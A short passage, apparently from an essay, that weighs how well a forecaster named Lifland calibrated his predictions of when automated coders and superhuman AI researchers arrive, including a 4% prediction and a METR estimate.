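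A coherent forecaster would also have allowed for undiscovered mistakes in their own model. Lifland tried to do this in December 2025 when he moved the late end of his range from 2062 to 2085. That change allowed for AI arriving later than the model predicted, but the November evidence suggests it could arrive earlier. If SAR does arrive in 2027, an automated coder will probably arrive before it, perhaps even before mid-2027. That date was Lifland's 10th percentile, meaning he gave an earlier arrival about a one-in-ten chance. An arrival in January 2027 would fall half a year before his range and raise its score from 58 to 63.

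The 4% is harder to excuse, because the model was built to predict the speed of AI-assisted research and the forecast was less than three months old. A forecaster who makes 25 independent predictions at 4% should still expect about one to come true. Whether this prediction came true depends on an estimate that METR thinks could be far off and that is based on evidence few people outside Anthropic have seen.
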